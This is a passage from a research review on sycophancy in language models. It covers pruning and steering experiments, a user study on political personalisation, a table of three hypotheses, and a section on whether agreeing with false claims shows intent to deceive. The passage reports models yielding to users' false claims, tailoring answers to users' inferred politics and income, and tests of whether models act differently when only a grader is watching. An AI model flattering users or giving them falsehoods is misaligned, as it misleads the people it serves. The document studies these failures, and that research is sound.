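| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 / 3.88 | 24.97 / 15.91 |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 / 2.95 | 19.06 / 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 / 2.86 | 24.86 / 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the influence of a user's false claim by 35% and that of a reliable source's correction by 53%. In Qwen, it reduced them by 42% and 25%. Pruning therefore weakened the unwanted influence of the false claim more than that of the correction in Qwen, but not in Llama.

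General damage from pruning is an unlikely explanation, because most benchmark scores changed little. The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not stopped using the prompt.

The researchers also chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. These included 39% of the weights chosen for sycophancy in Llama and 30% in Qwen, while weights chosen for factual recall included at most 1%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so the overlap between the two behaviours is less than half of what the method can reproduce. This is good evidence that they partly share a mechanism, though another part may handle only what users say.

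Pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise or validation of the user's moral views. The result therefore applies only to agreement with factual claims, and doesn't rule out that a user representation contributes to other kinds of flattery.

The paper's steering baseline shows how large off-target effects can be. The researchers computed the vector by subtracting the average activation without a user's wrong suggestion from the average with it, then chose the layer and strength that most favoured the right answer. Steering barely reduced Llama's rate of giving in on the familiar wording, from 57.4% to 55.0%, but cut its accuracy on an open-ended trivia test from 62.4% to 21.6%. The researchers had optimised the vector for a difference in scores on multiple-choice questions, which did not preserve the model's accuracy on other questions.

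### Agreement with a user's inferred politics

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for a user representation, although the study did not examine activations. In the study, 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then explained a possible US government policy on each of ten topics, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own political views.

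The models also described each student's politics from the history, and the students rated these descriptions from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate). If the model declined to guess, the rating was 0. Supplying the history did not by itself significantly change how closely the explanations matched the students' views, but each additional point of accuracy was associated with a match 0.20 points closer for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini.

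We would expect this if the models inferred the students' politics and used that inference. The students never stated an opinion on the policy in the request, so a reaction to phrases such as "I believe" is a less likely explanation. However, the study is correlational, and students who reveal more about their politics may also discuss subjects that influence the explanations directly.

Another weakness of the statistical analysis is that it includes a term for accuracy only in answers given with the history, and no separate term for how the same students rated answers without it. If some students rated everything generously, their high ratings for both the descriptions and the explanations could produce the correlation without any personalisation. Subtracting each student's rating of the answer without the history would remove this effect.

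A political explanation that mirrors the user's views is also not necessarily misleading. Jain and colleagues separately tested advice on ten conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In this test, how accurately a model had inferred the student's personality made no significant difference. Adding unrelated synthetic conversations to the context made Llama 4 Scout 15 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user. A longer context can therefore make a model more agreeable without giving it any information about the user.

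### Three hypotheses and their predictions

At least three hypotheses could explain why a model agrees with a user's false claim:

- **User representation:** the model consults what it has inferred about the user and adjusts its answer to suit them.
- **Wording habit:** phrases such as "I believe" and "Are you sure?" trigger agreement, whoever the user is.
- **Assertion as evidence:** the model gives weight to any claim in the prompt, and more weight to claims from sources that seem reliable.

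The table gives the result each hypothesis predicts. "Behaviour only" means experimenters varied prompts and measured answers without linking the variation to a specific representation.

| Hypothesis | Natural variation | Dose-matched steering | Verified erasure | Joint ablation | Off-target change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User representation | With the wording fixed, agreement depends on what the model infers about the user. **Behaviour only** | Giving one user another user's natural value changes agreement. **Untested** | Erasing user information stops agreement from depending on the user. **Untested** | Removing every route for user information reduces deference to users but not to textbooks. **Untested** | Other advice tailored to the user changes too. **Untested** |
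| Wording habit | Agreement depends on the phrase, not the user. **Behaviour only** | Moving the user representation has no effect, but moving the phrase's representation does. **Untested** | Erasing user information has no effect. **Untested** | Removing the heads for one phrase leaves the response to other phrases intact. **Partly tested** | Little changes when the phrase is absent. **Partly tested** |
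| Assertion as evidence | Agreement depends on how reliable the source seems. **Behaviour only** | Raising the represented reliability of any source increases agreement with it. **Untested** | Erasing reliability makes users and textbooks equally persuasive. **Untested** | Removing the shared components reduces deference to both. **Tested** | Useful corrections become less frequent. **Tested** |

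The last hypothesis has the most complete evidence, because pruning gave both results that the hypothesis predicts. This evidence counts against a mechanism that responds only to users. It doesn't fill the joint ablation cell for the user representation, because Shapira and colleagues chose weights for their effect on sycophantic answers, not for whether they carried information about the user.

The evidence on wording is mixed. Opinion heads respond to paraphrases and descriptions, so sycophancy can't be tied to a few fixed words, although a question such as "Are you sure?" involves different heads. The form of pushback also matters. Aamir and Bin Adil found 49 questions on which simple doubt made Qwen-7B change its answer but distress did not, and 15 with the reverse pattern. For Llama-8B, the numbers were 19 and 45. Neither doubt nor distress is evidence about the right answer, so these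 patterns more likely come from a difference in how the model families were trained.

The steering column is empty even though Chen, Ying and colleagues ran patching experiments that moved the opinion signal by its natural amount. All three hypotheses predict that removing the opinion will reduce agreement with it, so these experiments can't distinguish them. A test that distinguishes the hypotheses has to keep the opinion and change what the model represents about the opinion's source.

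More than one hypothesis about sycophantic answers may be true. A model that weighs claims by their source needs some representation of how reliable the user is, even if it infers nothing else about them. An experimenter could have two users reveal different levels of expertise in earlier conversations, then make the same false claim in the same words. If the model agrees more often with one of them, swapping the values that its expertise representation normally takes for each user should swap the rates of agreement. Repeating the test with the claim attributed to a textbook would show whether the effect is specific to the user.

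### Why causal use does not show intent

Such an experiment could show that a model gives a false answer because it represents its user as an expert. Intending to deceive the user, as ordinarily understood, involves treating the answer as false and giving it to make the user believe it. The experiment would establish neither, since the model may simply have given the user's opinion too much weight.

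The same is true of the dashboard study's false answer about flights to Hawaii. If ordinary users with little money received that answer, the model might have learned to associate low incomes with connecting flights. It would be using a representation of the user to produce a falsehood, but would not need to represent the direct flights it said didn't exist, or what the user would come to believe.

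There is little evidence that the models in these studies compute the right answer internally and then output a different one. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track which answer Llama favored at each layer, and found that it never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the user had stated a false opinion. However, the logit lens detects only information in a form that is ready for output, so the correct answer could still be present in another form.

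Shapira and colleagues tested whether the audience matters by telling the four frontier models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models could answer questions about who would see their reply. To check that they could also act on this information, the researchers included a separate points game in which the best choice depended on the audience.

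This is evidence against the idea that the models agreed in order to influence the user who was reading. But in both conditions, the prompt stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed a motive to please the user that exists in ordinary conversations. Training that rewards agreement could also produce a habit of agreeing that persists when no user is reading. Human approval would then explain how the model acquired the habit, even though the model was not seeking approval when it answered.

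Evidence that a model intends to deceive would have to involve the effect it expects its answer to have on the user. An experimenter could look for a representation of what the user will believe after reading each possible reply, then edit it while leaving the user's identity, the facts and the wording unchanged. Intent to deceive would become a much more plausible explanation if the model chose a false answer only when the edited representation indicated that the user would believe it, and could still identify the answer as false.
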